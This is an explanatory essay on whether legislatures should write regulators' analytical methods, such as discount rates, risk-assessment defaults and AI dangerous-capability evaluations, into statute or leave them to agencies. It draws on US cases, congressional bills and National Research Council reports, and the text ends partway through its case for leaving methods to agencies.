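# Should legislation fix the analytical methods regulators use, or leave them to agencies?

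## What an analytical method is, and who can fix it

An analytical method is the procedure, including its assumptions and numbers, that a regulator uses to turn evidence into an estimate of risk, cost or benefit. Laws often require a regulator to analyse a problem before acting on it, for example by weighing a rule's costs against its benefits or estimating how dangerous a chemical is. A legislature that imposes such a duty can also fix the method or leave it to the regulator.

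The United States has long debated whether legislation should fix regulators' analytical methods or leave them to agencies, mostly in the regulation of pollution, food, chemicals and workplaces. Legislators now face the same question in laws that require companies to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. The kinds of analysis at issue are cost-benefit analysis, risk assessment and dangerous-capability evaluation, and all three involve choices that the evidence alone does not settle.

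### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis estimates a rule's good and bad effects and compares them with those of the alternatives. Agencies express these effects in dollars where they can and describe the rest in words, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024). The analyst starts with the problem the rule is meant to solve, predicts what would happen without the rule and under each alternative, values the differences and adds them up. McCabe helped write air pollution rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the 2010s. In *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* (2026), she writes that industry supplied predictions of what pollution controls would cost, and economists put a value on the health effects, such as hospital visits and lost workdays, that cleaner air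 would avoid.

A rule's costs often come before its benefits, so analysts need a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. At a rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years is worth *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today. Because the rate compounds, a small difference in the rate makes a very large difference in present value over decades. Suppose a rule costs $100 million now and yields a single benefit of $1 billion in 50 years.

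| Discount rate | Value today of the benefit | Result after the $100 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $372 million | Gain of $272 million |
| 3% | $228 million | Gain of $128 million |
| 7% | $34 million | Loss of $66 million |

The rule passes at 2% and 3% and fails at 7%. The result changes at about 4.7%, although the rule, its cost and its benefit stay the same.

All three rates come from Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance to US agencies on analysing the effects of regulations. Under the 2003 edition, agencies used both 3% and 7%, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The 3% rate approximates the return on long-term government debt, and the 7% rate the pre-tax return on private capital. The 2023 edition lowered the rate to 2%, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. The budget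 office withdrew that edition in February 2025 and reinstated the older one, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. An agency following the 2003 edition would publish two answers for the rule in the table, one favourable and one unfavourable, and would have to explain which one it was acting on.

Conventions about what to count can matter as much as the discount rate. Circular A-4 treats a tax payment as a transfer, in which one party's loss is another's gain, and instructs agencies to exclude transfers from the totals and discuss them separately. Equitable Growth (2018), a research organisation, objects that this is of little use for tax rules, since revenue is a major benefit of getting people to comply. *Reforming regulation* (Leiserson 2026) gives a recent example. In 2024 the US Treasury announced actions against a tax avoidance strategy used by large partnerships,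 which it estimated would raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the Trump administration later proposed to reverse one part of the initiative, the only material economic effect its analysis found was a $163 million saving in compliance costs. The $100 billion estimate is for the whole initiative, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But the analysis left the lost revenue out of the comparison, and a reversal analysed in this way will nearly always look like a gain.

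### Risk assessment

Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm is at a given exposure, before anyone decides what to do about it. US agencies that regulate toxic chemicals generally follow four steps, which come from the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book:

- Hazard identification establishes whether a substance causes a particular health effect at all.
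- Dose-response assessment establishes how the probability of the effect changes with the amount of exposure.
- Exposure assessment establishes how much of the substance people take in, before or after controls.
- Risk characterisation combines these findings into a description of the risk to people, including how uncertain it is.

The difficulty is greatest in the dose-response step. Laboratories give animals high doses because an experiment of practical size cannot detect a small increase in cancer. People are usually exposed to far lower doses, so the assessor has to extend a curve well beyond the data. GAO's *Chemical Risk Assessment* (2001), a review by the audit office of Congress, cites a study of five mathematical models that gave essentially the same curve at high doses, but whose estimates at low doses differed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. No experiment of the time could show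 which model was right, because the effects at low doses are too small to observe.

Agencies fill such gaps with default assumptions, which they use where the science does not settle a point. For carcinogens, the usual default has been that no dose is safe and that risk falls in proportion to dose. For most other effects, agencies have assumed that a harmless dose exists. They find the highest dose at which animals show no harm and divide it by safety factors. If that dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, an agency might divide by 10 in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others, which leaves 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. The agency considers this intake acceptable, but the method does not estimate how many people would fall ill at a higher one.

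The Red Book identified at least 50 points in a cancer assessment where the assessor must use judgment, and agencies have sometimes chosen differently. GAO found that in 2001 EPA converted oral doses from animals to people by body weight raised to the power of three-quarters, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used plain body weight. For a 350-gram rat and a 70-kilogram person, that difference alone makes EPA's estimate of the human risk nearly four times OSHA's. For cancer-causing drug residues in meat, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made several cautious assumptions, including that farmers treat every marketed animal with the drug, that the residue is at the permitted limit, and that the consumer eats more than most people do. FDA acknowledged that the combination probably overstates the risk, but defended it by citing its legal duty to be reasonably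 certain that the public will not be harmed. Some critics consider such assumptions far too cautious, while others complain that they neglect the combined effect of several chemicals or the most sensitive people. A default is partly a policy choice about which way to err, which is one reason legislators take an interest in what looks like a technical matter.

### Dangerous-capability evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as materially helping to build a weapon. The testers, who may work for the developer, a government institute or an outside firm, give the model tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity and compare its performance with a threshold. The method includes the tasks, the threshold and the elicitation, which is the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further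 training. Elicitation matters because a poor result may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers did not try hard enough. A model that fails on a single attempt may succeed with a hundred attempts and access to specialist software. Such a test resembles hazard identification in chemical risk assessment, because it helps show whether a model could contribute to a harm but does not measure how often anyone would use it that way.

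### Five degrees of specificity

Statutes differ in how much of the method they fix. The table gives a phrase from US law for each degree of specificity.

| Degree | Statute | Wording | What the agency still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on method | Clean Air Act, section 109 (air quality standards) | "requisite to protect the public health" | The whole method |
| A duty to analyse | Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 | "qualitative and quantitative assessment of the anticipated costs and benefits" | How to estimate and value the effects |
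| A quality standard | Toxic Substances Control Act, as amended in 2016 | "consistent with the best available science" | Which methods meet the standard |
| Listed factors | Commodity Exchange Act, section 15(a) | "considerations of price discovery", among five headings | How to measure each factor and what weight to give it |
| A named method or number | Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 | "an additional tenfold margin of safety" | Whether reliable data justify a different factor |

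The statutes do not fit neatly into these categories. Section 109 fixes no method, and EPA's assessors decide such matters as whether to assume a safe dose. But section 108, on the scientific criteria behind the same air standards, sets a quality standard by requiring those criteria to reflect "the latest scientific knowledge". The tenfold margin protects infants and children from pesticide residues in food, and in the example above it would lower the acceptable intake from 0.1 to 0.01 milligrams. Congress in effect wrote this margin into law as a default assumption, which EPA may replace with another factor if reliable data show that the other factor will be safe.

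A decision rule is a statutory instruction on what to do with the result of an analysis, whereas an analytical method is a way of carrying the analysis out. For example, the Consumer Product Safety Act requires a safety commission to find that a rule's expected benefits "bear a reasonable relationship to its costs", but that requirement does not specify the discount rate or the value of an avoided injury. A statute could also fix the discount rate but let the agency adopt a rule that fails the test.

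In practice, analytical methods and decision rules can be hard to separate. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" way of controlling a dangerous chemical. This was a decision rule, but EPA could satisfy it only by comparing alternatives. A federal appeals court threw out the agency's asbestos ban in 1991, in part because EPA had not examined whether the substitutes for asbestos would themselves endanger health (Cecot 2020, *Congress and the Stability of the Cost-Benefit Analysis Consensus*). The Delaney clause, a provision of food law, sets both a method and a decision rule in one sentence. Under it, a single adequate study showing that a food additive causes cancer in animals makes the additive a carcinogen in law, and FDA may not approve it. FDA need not weigh other evidence or carry out the remaining three steps of a risk assessment.

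### Who can fix a method

Legislatures, presidents, agencies, courts and standards bodies all fix analytical methods. They differ mainly in how hard their choices are to undo.

A method in a statute lasts until the legislature passes another statute. The "least burdensome" wording stood for 40 years, 25 of them after the asbestos decision, although EPA barely used its power to ban chemicals in that time. A court's reading of a statute is about as durable, since only the same court, a higher one or the legislature can change it. In September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled that EPA must judge the risk of each use of a chemical already on the market separately, and may not issue one verdict on the chemical as a whole (Legal 500, *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review*, 2026). It also ruled that EPA may not assume that workers go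 without protective equipment where the record indicates otherwise. Both points concern method, and the second deals with an ordinary default assumption. Such rulings are not the norm. Cecot finds courts more willing to examine the scope and openness of an agency's cost-benefit analysis than its particular assumptions.

An agency can bind itself to a method by regulation. To change the method, it must then publish a proposal, take and answer public comments, and usually pass White House review. In September 2025, EPA proposed replacing its 2024 procedures for evaluating chemicals. It sent the final text for review on November 4, 2026, more than a year later, and the change was still not complete.

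Guidance is a document in which an agency or the White House sets out methods without the force of law, and it is much quicker to change. In January 2026 EPA announced in the explanatory text of a rule about turbines that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, as Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains. A president can act even faster by signing an order to the agencies. The return to the 2003 edition of Circular A-4 began with one sentence of such an order. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* quotes that sentence and notes experts' objection that a statute requires peer review of this guidance.

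Standards bodies and international committees fix methods that governments then adopt. The US Department of Transportation classifies hazardous cargo by criteria that follow United Nations recommendations, so it does not need to develop its own. The outside body can revise its text whenever its members agree, but US regulations normally refer to a dated edition, so a revision has no legal effect in the US until the agency adopts it.

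### The position in the United States

The general duty to analyse the costs and benefits of federal rules comes from an executive order rather than a statute. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs rulemaking, contains no explicit requirement for cost-benefit analysis. President Reagan imposed one by executive order in 1981, and President Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force. Under it, agencies are to "assess all costs and benefits of available regulatory alternatives", including those they cannot quantify, and to select the approaches that "maximize net benefits". The order combines a duty to analyse with a decision rule, and leaves most of the method to Circular A-4. The circular rests partly on the order and partly on the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act of 2000, according to the Office of Management and Budget (2023), the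 White House office that issues it.

Only rules with large economic effects require the fullest analysis. The 1993 threshold was $100 million a year, which President Biden doubled in 2023. For decades presidents exempted the independent agencies, such as the Federal Communications Commission, because Congress had designed them to operate separately from the president. Executive Order 14215 of February 2025 ended the exemption for most of them by requiring "so-called independent agencies" to submit significant rules for White House review (quoted in George Mason University's *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, 2025).

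The order has two limits that matter when comparing it with a statute. First, courts will not enforce it, so an agency that analyses badly, or not at all, answers to the White House. A judge will normally review the analysis only if the agency relies on it or a statute requires it. Second, the order gives way to the statute under which an agency acts. Much of the Clean Air Act directs EPA to set standards using factors other than a monetary comparison of costs and health benefits, and EPA may then produce a cost-benefit analysis for the White House but decide on different grounds. The Congressional Research Service describes the analysis as one of several inputs, alongside statutory mandates and the administration's priorities.

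Congress has added requirements case by case. Some cut across agencies, such as the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980, which requires an analysis of effects on small businesses. Most apply to one agency or one programme. Cecot searched the federal code for laws with explicit cost-benefit provisions on rulemaking and found 35 passed from 1981 to 2018. Seventeen require an agency to consider costs and benefits. Six require that a rule's benefits justify its costs, which makes them decision rules. Another six require a report to Congress, two require an agency to prepare an analysis, and two require a review of existing rules. In the summary, Cecot counts five laws that waive a requirement, but the accompanying table lists six. Some laws fall under two headings, so the figures add up to more than 35.

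Twenty-five of the 35 laws (71%) passed under divided government, including six passed when each party held one chamber. Cecot takes this as a sign that Congress values cost-benefit analysis as a check on agencies controlled by a president of the other party. The share by itself is weak evidence for that, because government was divided in 14 of the period's 19 Congresses (74%). The better evidence is that seven of the laws passed in 1995 and 1996, when a newly Republican Congress faced President Clinton.

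The count also shows that Congress seldom legislates on the subject. In all but one of those Congresses, such laws made up less than 1% of enactments. The count's categories record whether an agency must do an analysis and what it must do with the result, but barely cover the method. The count excludes provisions on risk assessment unless they mention costs and benefits, so it omits the tenfold margin for children. The nearest equivalent for risk assessment is GAO's finding that most statutes supply a general framework and leave the specific assumptions to the agencies.

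## The case for writing methods into statute

For decades some judges, scholars and legislators have argued that Congress should write more of regulators' analytical methods into statute. They argue that methods involve value choices that elected legislators should make, and that courts can enforce only written standards. They add that a common method makes different agencies' results comparable, and that a method in a statute survives a change of president. Some supporters want less regulation and others want more.

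### Value choices and elected legislators

Justice William Rehnquist made the argument about value choices in a 1980 case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires OSHA's standard for a toxic material to ensure, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material impairment of health. OSHA had found no safe level of benzene, so it lowered the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, the lowest level it considered feasible. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit. Antonin Scalia's *A Note on the Benzene Case* describes the votes as a three-one-one-four split. The largest group in the majority held that OSHA first had to show a significant risk. Rehnquist agreed with the result, but because he thought Congress had never decided what it wanted OSHA to do.

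According to Rehnquist, Congress faced a clear and difficult choice. It could have told OSHA to weigh statistical lives against industrial resources, or to protect life unless doing so would massively disrupt an industry. An early draft of the Act required that no employee suffer any impairment. One senator feared this would require absolute safety, so a committee added a reference to feasibility. Another still thought the sentence, read literally, could close every business in the country. The final wording was a compromise that Rehnquist called "a legislative mirage" in which each side saw what it wanted. OSHA took "feasible" to mean technologically and economically achievable, while industry took it to mean worth the cost.

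Rehnquist relied on the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to another branch. When Congress gives an agency discretion, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Court had struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. *It All Started with Benzene* (Sunstein 2024) dates the doctrine's return to the Benzene case. Rehnquist would have struck out the sentence for any substance without a known safe level. Until Congress acted, OSHA would then have had to choose between a completely safe standard and no standard.

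Justice Neil Gorsuch developed the argument in his dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). A federal law had let the attorney general decide how its registration rules applied to some 500,000 people convicted of sex offences before it passed. Gorsuch would have courts ask whether a statute leaves the executive only to find facts, whether it sets the criteria for judging those facts, and above all whether Congress made the policy judgments. If Congress leaves those judgments to the executive, he warned, legislators can take credit for tackling a problem and blame the executive for the solution it adopts.

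Both justices were concerned with what a regulator should aim at, which is closer to a decision rule than to an analytical method. Their argument extends to methods only if a method can settle the same question. *Good Science, Bad Regulation, and Toxic Risk Assessment* (Latin, 1988) provides evidence that it can. Under President Carter, agencies usually considered a risk above one death per million exposed people unacceptable if they could feasibly control it. Under President Reagan, they tolerated risks of one in 10,000, and in some settings one in 100. The tolerable risk therefore rose by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. But rival experts gave FDA risk estimates for the sweetener saccharin that differed by a factor of more than a million. An official who chooses among such estimates can decide the outcome before anyone discusses how much risk to tolerate.

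Agencies can also present these choices as science. Coglianese and Marchant (2004), in *Shifting Sands*, studied the limits on ozone and particles that EPA adopted in 1997. Neither pollutant appears to have a level with no health effects, so science alone cannot determine where to set the limit. When EPA proposed the limits in November 1996, its head, Carol Browner, said the real question was one of judgment. Four months later, during a fierce public dispute, she said it was one of science. EPA's own scientific advisers had described the choice as a policy judgment. Coglianese and Marchant argue that this tactic succeeds because judges tend to defer to agencies on science. An agency that treats a value choice as a scientific finding, they say, never has to give a consistent reason for it. Marchant had earlier represented the truckers' association that challenged the limits, but Browner's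 two statements are on the public record.

Coglianese and Marchant want Congress to amend the Clean Air Act so that EPA must justify its limits by a clear policy principle, such as avoiding unacceptable risks or balancing costs and benefits. They think this will almost certainly mean letting EPA consider costs. The amendment would prescribe a decision rule rather than an analytical method, and EPA would still choose how to estimate the risks.

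The nondelegation argument has mostly failed as constitutional law. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Labor Department and two unions argued that Congress had already balanced costs and benefits in the 1970 Act. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed, finding a clear instruction in the sentence that Rehnquist had called a mirage. In *Gundy*, Justice Elena Kagan replied that if the registration law was unconstitutional, so was "most of Government". The Court kept its lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. Congress had listed what the Federal Communications Commission must consider when deciding which services qualify, including whether they are essential to education, health or safety, but had let it revise the list as technology changed. Gorsuch dissented again and called for tests beyond the "intelligible principle"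 (Howe and Shemtob, 2025, *Justices pass on opportunity to further limit the power of federal agencies*).

The argument can still serve as advice to legislators, whatever the courts require. The main objection is that legislators can decide how cautious a regulator should be without choosing its dose-response model. Congress could provide much of what Rehnquist and Gorsuch wanted from it by enacting a decision rule.

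### Standards that courts can enforce

A judge reviewing a regulation needs a standard for judging the agency's analysis. In *Codifying the Cost-Benefit State*, Mannix and Dooling, who both used to work in the White House office that reviews regulations, conclude that neither presidents nor Congress has provided clear standards for this. Judges do not enforce Executive Order 12866. The Administrative Procedure Act lets them set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", but they may look only for a clear error and may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's.

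Suppose an agency discounts future benefits at 7%. If a statute fixed the rate at 3%, a judge could find the mistake in minutes. Without such a statute, the judge must decide whether 7% is unreasonable, although economists disagree about the right rate.

Without written standards, lawyers disagree about what the courts require. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on shareholder votes, partly because the commission had neither quantified certain costs adequately nor explained why it could not. Some scholars read the decision as requiring careful cost-benefit analysis wherever a statute does not forbid it, while the law professor Adrian Vermeule dismisses it as an outlier. The Supreme Court has also changed direction. In 2001 it held that EPA could not consider costs under one section of the Clean Air Act, because the text did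 not clearly allow it. In 2015 it held that the words "appropriate and necessary" in another section required EPA to consider them. Mannix and Dooling approve of the trend, but point out that a phrase such as "makes good sense", which the Court used in a case between those two, does not help a judge check an estimate.

Their remedy is a binding executive rule rather than a statute, which they call a "rule on rules". The president would order the White House office to write a regulation on how agencies must analyse their rules, and courts would enforce it. It might, for example, require agencies to consider alternatives besides the status quo. The model is the regulation on environmental impact statements. A 1970 statute required agencies to assess the environmental effects of their actions, and courts interpreted it in conflicting ways. In 1977 President Carter ordered a White House council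 to issue binding regulations. The statute did not expressly authorise the council to do so, but in 1979 the Supreme Court wrote that the council's interpretation of the statute deserved substantial deference.

That precedent has since become an argument for using a statute instead. In November 2024 a panel of the appeals court in Washington concluded that the council never had the power to issue binding rules. President Trump revoked Carter's order in January 2025, and the council withdrew the regulations later that year. A "rule on rules" would be open to the same challenge, and a president who disliked it could start repealing it at once.

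Enforceable standards also give a rule's opponents more grounds to sue. In his dissent in the Benzene case, Justice Thurgood Marshall raised a related concern, that workers remain exposed while the science is unsettled if courts insist on proof of how many lives a rule would save. OSHA had found that it could not estimate that number even roughly for its new benzene limit without making assumptions that much of the medical community would consider absurd. Supporters of enforcement reply that agencies analyse more carefully when they expect a judge to read the result. Reeve Bull and Jerry Ellig have tested this claim with data on individual rules.

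### Results that legislators can compare

Congress first called for cost-benefit analysis because it had to compare rival projects. At the start of the twentieth century, several port cities competing for the same trade wanted federal money to improve their harbours. Mannix and Dooling recount that Congress, in a series of laws starting with the River and Harbor Act of 1902, directed the Army Corps of Engineers to identify the benefits and costs of each option. Such reports are useful only if the engineers count trade in the same way at every port. If they count ships that one harbour would merely take from its neighbour, but leave such ships out when assessing another, the ranking will reflect the difference in method rather than the merits of the harbours.

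Regulators' estimates have the same problem, as the nearly fourfold gap between EPA's and OSHA's dose conversions shows. Suppose each agency proposes a $100 million rule that reduces exposure to the same chemical by the same amount. If OSHA predicted that its rule would prevent 10 cancers, EPA would predict nearly 40 from the same data. The estimated cost per cancer prevented would be $10 million for OSHA's rule and about $2.5 million for EPA's. A legislator who compared the two figures would wrongly conclude that EPA's rule was more cost-effective.

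Methods also vary within an agency. Latin found that assessors often made a cautious assumption on one uncertain point, used a middling estimate on another, and chose whatever was cheapest or most convenient on a third. The agencies never explained why, and the officials who relied on the results may not have noticed. In 2019 EPA's administrator, Andrew Wheeler, wrote that the agency had historically treated costs and benefits differently depending on the office and the law involved. He told each office to draft its own rule on the subject. Mannix and Dooling doubt that this law-by-law approach can produce consistency across government.

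Some of these differences are deliberate, however. Congress told FDA to be reasonably certain that a drug residue will do no harm, and told OSHA to protect workers as far as is feasible. A uniform method could override those choices. Any error in the method would also affect every agency at once.

### Methods that outlast a president

A new president can quickly undo guidance but not a statute, which matters to anyone planning beyond the next election. A company may expect to use its pollution controls for 30 years, and the case for requiring them may depend on a discount rate that changes twice in that time.

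Gorsuch gave a constitutional version of this argument in *Gundy*. He wrote that the framers made legislation difficult partly to give people stable and predictable rules, whereas rules made by the executive alone may express only the will of the current president. His example was the different instructions that successive attorneys general had issued on past offenders. Kagan weakened this example by answering that the changes concerned guidelines for the states, and that the registration rule itself had stayed in force since 2007 with one technical change.

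Latin describes a dispute more directly about analytical methods. After largely failing to loosen environmental regulation, the Reagan administration revised the principles agencies used to assess cancer risks, in the name of "good science". Officials said they wanted assessments to be consistent and credible. Albert Gore, then a congressman, accused them of controlling the science to control the conclusions. Latin thinks both descriptions may be partly right. If Gore's description is right, a change of method can have the same effect as a change in the law without a vote in Congress, and fixing the method in statute would prevent that.

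But a statute protects a bad method just as well as a good one, as the long life of the "least burdensome" test for chemicals showed.

### The deregulatory and protective wings

Most bills to write analysis into general law have come from people who want fewer or cheaper regulations. In 1981 senators introduced a regulatory reform bill that would have written into statute the cost-benefit analysis Reagan had just imposed by executive order. The Senate passed it 94 to 0 in March 1982, but the House never voted on it.

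The 1995 bills prescribed methods in more detail. The House, newly under Republican control, passed the Risk Assessment and Cost-Benefit Act by 286 votes to 141. It would have required agencies, where feasible, to accompany any numerical risk they published with a best estimate, a range of uncertainty and a comparison with everyday risks. The requirement for a best estimate would have lowered many reported risks, although it looks neutral. Agencies had often reported an upper limit, the highest risk that the data could plausibly support, and a best estimate is normally lower. A related bill failed in the Senate after three attempts to end debate, the last of which fell two votes short.

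Members of Congress continued the effort with the Regulatory Accountability Act, introducing versions in 2011, 2013, 2015 and 2017, none of which became law. The 2017 version, which the House passed, would have required agencies to assess costs and benefits. Agencies would generally have had to choose the least costly option that met the statute's objectives, unless another option's extra benefits justified its extra cost. But the bill let the White House office write the guidelines for estimating those costs and benefits. Its sponsors mainly wanted to fix the duty to analyse and the decision rule, and were content to leave the discount rate to the executive.

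Those who want statutes to require more protective methods have had fewer bills, but one of those bills set a numerical safety factor. In 1993 the National Research Council reported that infants and children can be more sensitive to pesticides than adults and eat more of certain foods relative to their weight. It recommended an extra safety factor of up to 10 where evidence on children was incomplete. Congress put the tenfold factor into the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which the House passed unanimously.

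Because EPA needs reliable data to depart from the factor, the 1996 law puts the burden of producing evidence on whoever wants a smaller one. A gap in the evidence on children, which might have gone unnoticed under the ordinary method, now keeps the permitted level low, so a manufacturer that wants a higher level has a reason to pay for the missing studies. The law does not fix the final number in each assessment, and EPA has since decided for many pesticides that the data justify a smaller factor or none.

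Latin's article gives the reasoning for such a rule. A scientist who lacks adequate data can suspend judgment, but a regulator who does so leaves the chemical in use. Delay is therefore a decision that favours whoever profits from the present situation. Latin argues that if an agency must find the most scientifically plausible answer to every uncertain point in each assessment, the public will probably get less protection, decisions will cost more, and companies or officials hostile to regulation will have more chances to obstruct it. More research might not have helped, because many of the questions had no reliable answer and were unlikely to get one soon.

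A regulator may therefore do better to settle recurring questions in advance with a protective assumption than to reopen them for every chemical. Latin wanted agencies to choose these assumptions openly, after public debate, and did not ask Congress to write them into law. He wanted agencies to consider the priorities in their statutes, the burden of reopening the same question, and how bad the result would be if an estimate were wrong. But he warned that agencies could undermine a statute's preference for safety through technical choices that few people notice. The 1996 law addresses that danger by barring EPA from dropping the children's factor without showing its reasons.

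### Controlling an agency that Congress cannot watch

Political scientists have an explanation for why both the left and the right try to write analytical methods into law. Congress relies on agencies such as EPA, whose staff know far more than legislators about what a rule would achieve and may have aims of their own. Legislators have neither the time nor the expertise to investigate every decision, and laws that reverse a decision afterwards are hard to pass.

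Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in two articles in the late 1980s that legislatures use procedure to solve this problem in advance. When an agency must publish a proposal and its analysis, the affected groups learn of it before the agency commits itself, and they alert their representatives. Legislatures can also use procedure to favour the groups that helped pass the law, most simply by placing the burden of proof on their opponents. Both left and right have used this technique. The "least burdensome" test helped chemical manufacturers by requiring EPA to show that milder controls would not be enough. The tenfold factor helps children because EPA needs reliable data before it may relax the factor. In each case, the coalition that passed the law continued to influence decisions after its members had moved on to other business.

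Eric Posner applied this reasoning to cost-benefit analysis in *Controlling Agencies with Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2001). He treats the analysis as a way for agencies to inform the politicians who oversee them, and shows that it can increase regulation. Suppose an agency proposes ten rules. By the legislature's own reckoning, five would each gain $50 million and five would each lose $70 million, but legislators cannot tell which are which. The average rule loses $10 million, so they would rather block all ten. If an analysis identifies the good ones, they can allow those five and gain $250 million. The example works whatever legislators value, so even those who care little about economic efficiency have a reason to demand the analysis.

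This reasoning also supports fixing the method in statute, not only the duty to analyze rules. An agency that chooses its own discount rate and default assumptions may be able to make a bad rule look like a good one, and legislators then learn little from the analysis. But a legislature that knows too little to supervise an agency may also know too little to choose its methods. It can take expert advice, as Congress did from the National Research Council on pesticides, but that advice reflects what the experts knew when the law was written.

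## The case for leaving methods to agencies

Supporters of leaving methods to agencies argue that regulators know the evidence better than legislators do and can respond sooner when it changes. They also argue that hazards differ too much for one method to suit them all, and that every statutory clause on methods creates another ground for a lawsuit. Two National Research Council reports, from 1983 and 2007, make many of these arguments. Both recommend that agencies follow written methods rather than improvise, but be able to revise those methods without a new law.

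### Keeping up with the science

Risk assessors work with little data. Copeland (2008), in *OMB and Risk Assessment*, cites a 1998 EPA finding that a full set of toxicity data existed for only about 7% of the 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest volumes. For 43%, there were no public data. A review in 2000 found that federal surveys measured the general population's exposure to only 6% of more than 1,400 chemicals of concern.

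New research can fill gaps in the data and make a default assumption unnecessary. For example, an assessor may assume that people break down a chemical the same way rats do until someone measures how people do it. The agency can then drop the assumption if it comes from the agency's own guidance, but not if a statute requires it without exceptions.

Congress is also poorly equipped to settle technical disputes. Coodley, who was counsel to a Senate subcommittee on science, wrote in *Risk in the 1980's* (1984) that congressional hearings are politically charged, that participants have often fixed their goals in advance, and that hearings rarely refine controversial points. Coodley doubted that bills then before Congress to centralise scientific fact-finding would make decisions more consistent, and thought coordination between agencies and panels of scientific advisers was more realistic.

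Agencies can be slow too. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) reports that some complex risk assessments take decades to complete. These delays are in applying methods rather than revising them, but they suggest that an agency with the power to move quickly will not always do so.

### The Red Book's recommendations

The Red Book, a 1983 report by a National Academies committee, contains the most detailed proposal for keeping methods out of statute. Congress had asked whether to separate risk assessment from regulatory decisions, whether to give it to a single organisation serving every agency, and whether agencies could share uniform guidelines. The committee opposed moving risk assessment out of the agencies but supported uniform guidelines.

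The guidelines would state in advance how an assessor should draw conclusions from incomplete data. A guideline might, for example, name the model for estimating effects at low doses. The assessor would use this default unless evidence about a chemical justified another choice, and would have to explain any departure to a panel of independent scientists. The committee feared that rigid guidelines would exclude relevant evidence about particular chemicals and keep obsolete concepts in use. But it rejected broad statements of principle too, because they could leave assessors too much discretion.

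The National Academies committee proposed dividing the work of writing the guidelines between scientists and officials. Congress would charter a permanent board of experts, independent of regulatory policy-making, to draft them. The board would recommend a method if scientists generally agreed on it. Otherwise, it would rule out the options that science could not support and describe the evidence for the rest. Agencies would choose among the remaining options after public comment, because the choice involved policy. Committee members disagreed about whether the board should say which of these options it thought was best supported. Some worried that scientists would then be making policy and presenting it as science.

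Agencies would adopt the guidelines as established procedures rather than regulations, to make them easier to amend. Agencies would still have to follow the guidelines until the next revision, and a company or campaign group could cite a departure from them when challenging a decision in court. Anyone could also argue that a guideline was unsound or did not fit a particular case. The board would review the guidelines periodically as the science developed.

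The committee rejected a central risk assessment body for several reasons. It surveyed agencies and found no clear evidence that separating assessors from policy staff reduced political influence on assessments. The two groups also need to talk to each other, since an assessor cannot estimate the exposure that would remain under each option without knowing the options. A separate body would probably respond more slowly to an agency's needs, and the reorganisation would disrupt existing work. The committee thought the basic problem was a shortage of knowledge about the hazards, which no reorganisation would fix.

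The Red Book gives only partial support to agencies that want to choose their own methods. Agencies often said they needed different methods because their statutes had different aims. The committee replied that two agencies could use the same estimate of a chemical's risk and still regulate it differently. It wanted a central authority, such as the White House science office, to coordinate the agencies so that all of them adopted the same guidelines. Agencies' methods still differed 18 years after the Red Book, when GAO's 2001 review found EPA and OSHA converting animal doses by different formulas.

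### The White House bulletin of 2006

In January 2006 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a bulletin that would set minimum standards for federal risk assessments. According to Copeland, the draft had six general standards, a seventh for rules with economic effects of at least $1 billion a year, and nine more for "influential" assessments. An assessment was influential if the agency could reasonably expect it to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions.

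Some of the standards covered presentation, such as requiring an executive summary, while others fixed parts of the method. An influential assessment had to highlight a central estimate of risk as well as high and low ones, describe the uncertainty in its main findings, and say which health effects counted as adverse. It also had to be reproducible, so that outsiders using the same data and methods would get similar results. For the billion-dollar rules, agencies had to do a formal numerical analysis of the uncertainty in costs and benefits.

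A National Research Council committee independently reviewed OMB's proposed bulletin on risk assessment at the request of OMB and seven departments and agencies (*Scientific Review of the Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin*, 2007). The committee initially assumed that it would suggest amendments, but it unanimously recommended that OMB withdraw the bulletin, which it called "fundamentally flawed".

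One of its main objections was that the hazards were too varied. Federal agencies assess the risk from a dose of a chemical, but also the risk that a nuclear power plant or air-traffic control system will malfunction or a dam will collapse. An engineer assessing a dam estimates how likely a flood is and whether the structure would withstand it, and has no dose-response curve to extend. The bulletin drew most of its examples from human health, although it also covered NASA and the Department of Energy, for which the failure of machines and structures is a major concern.

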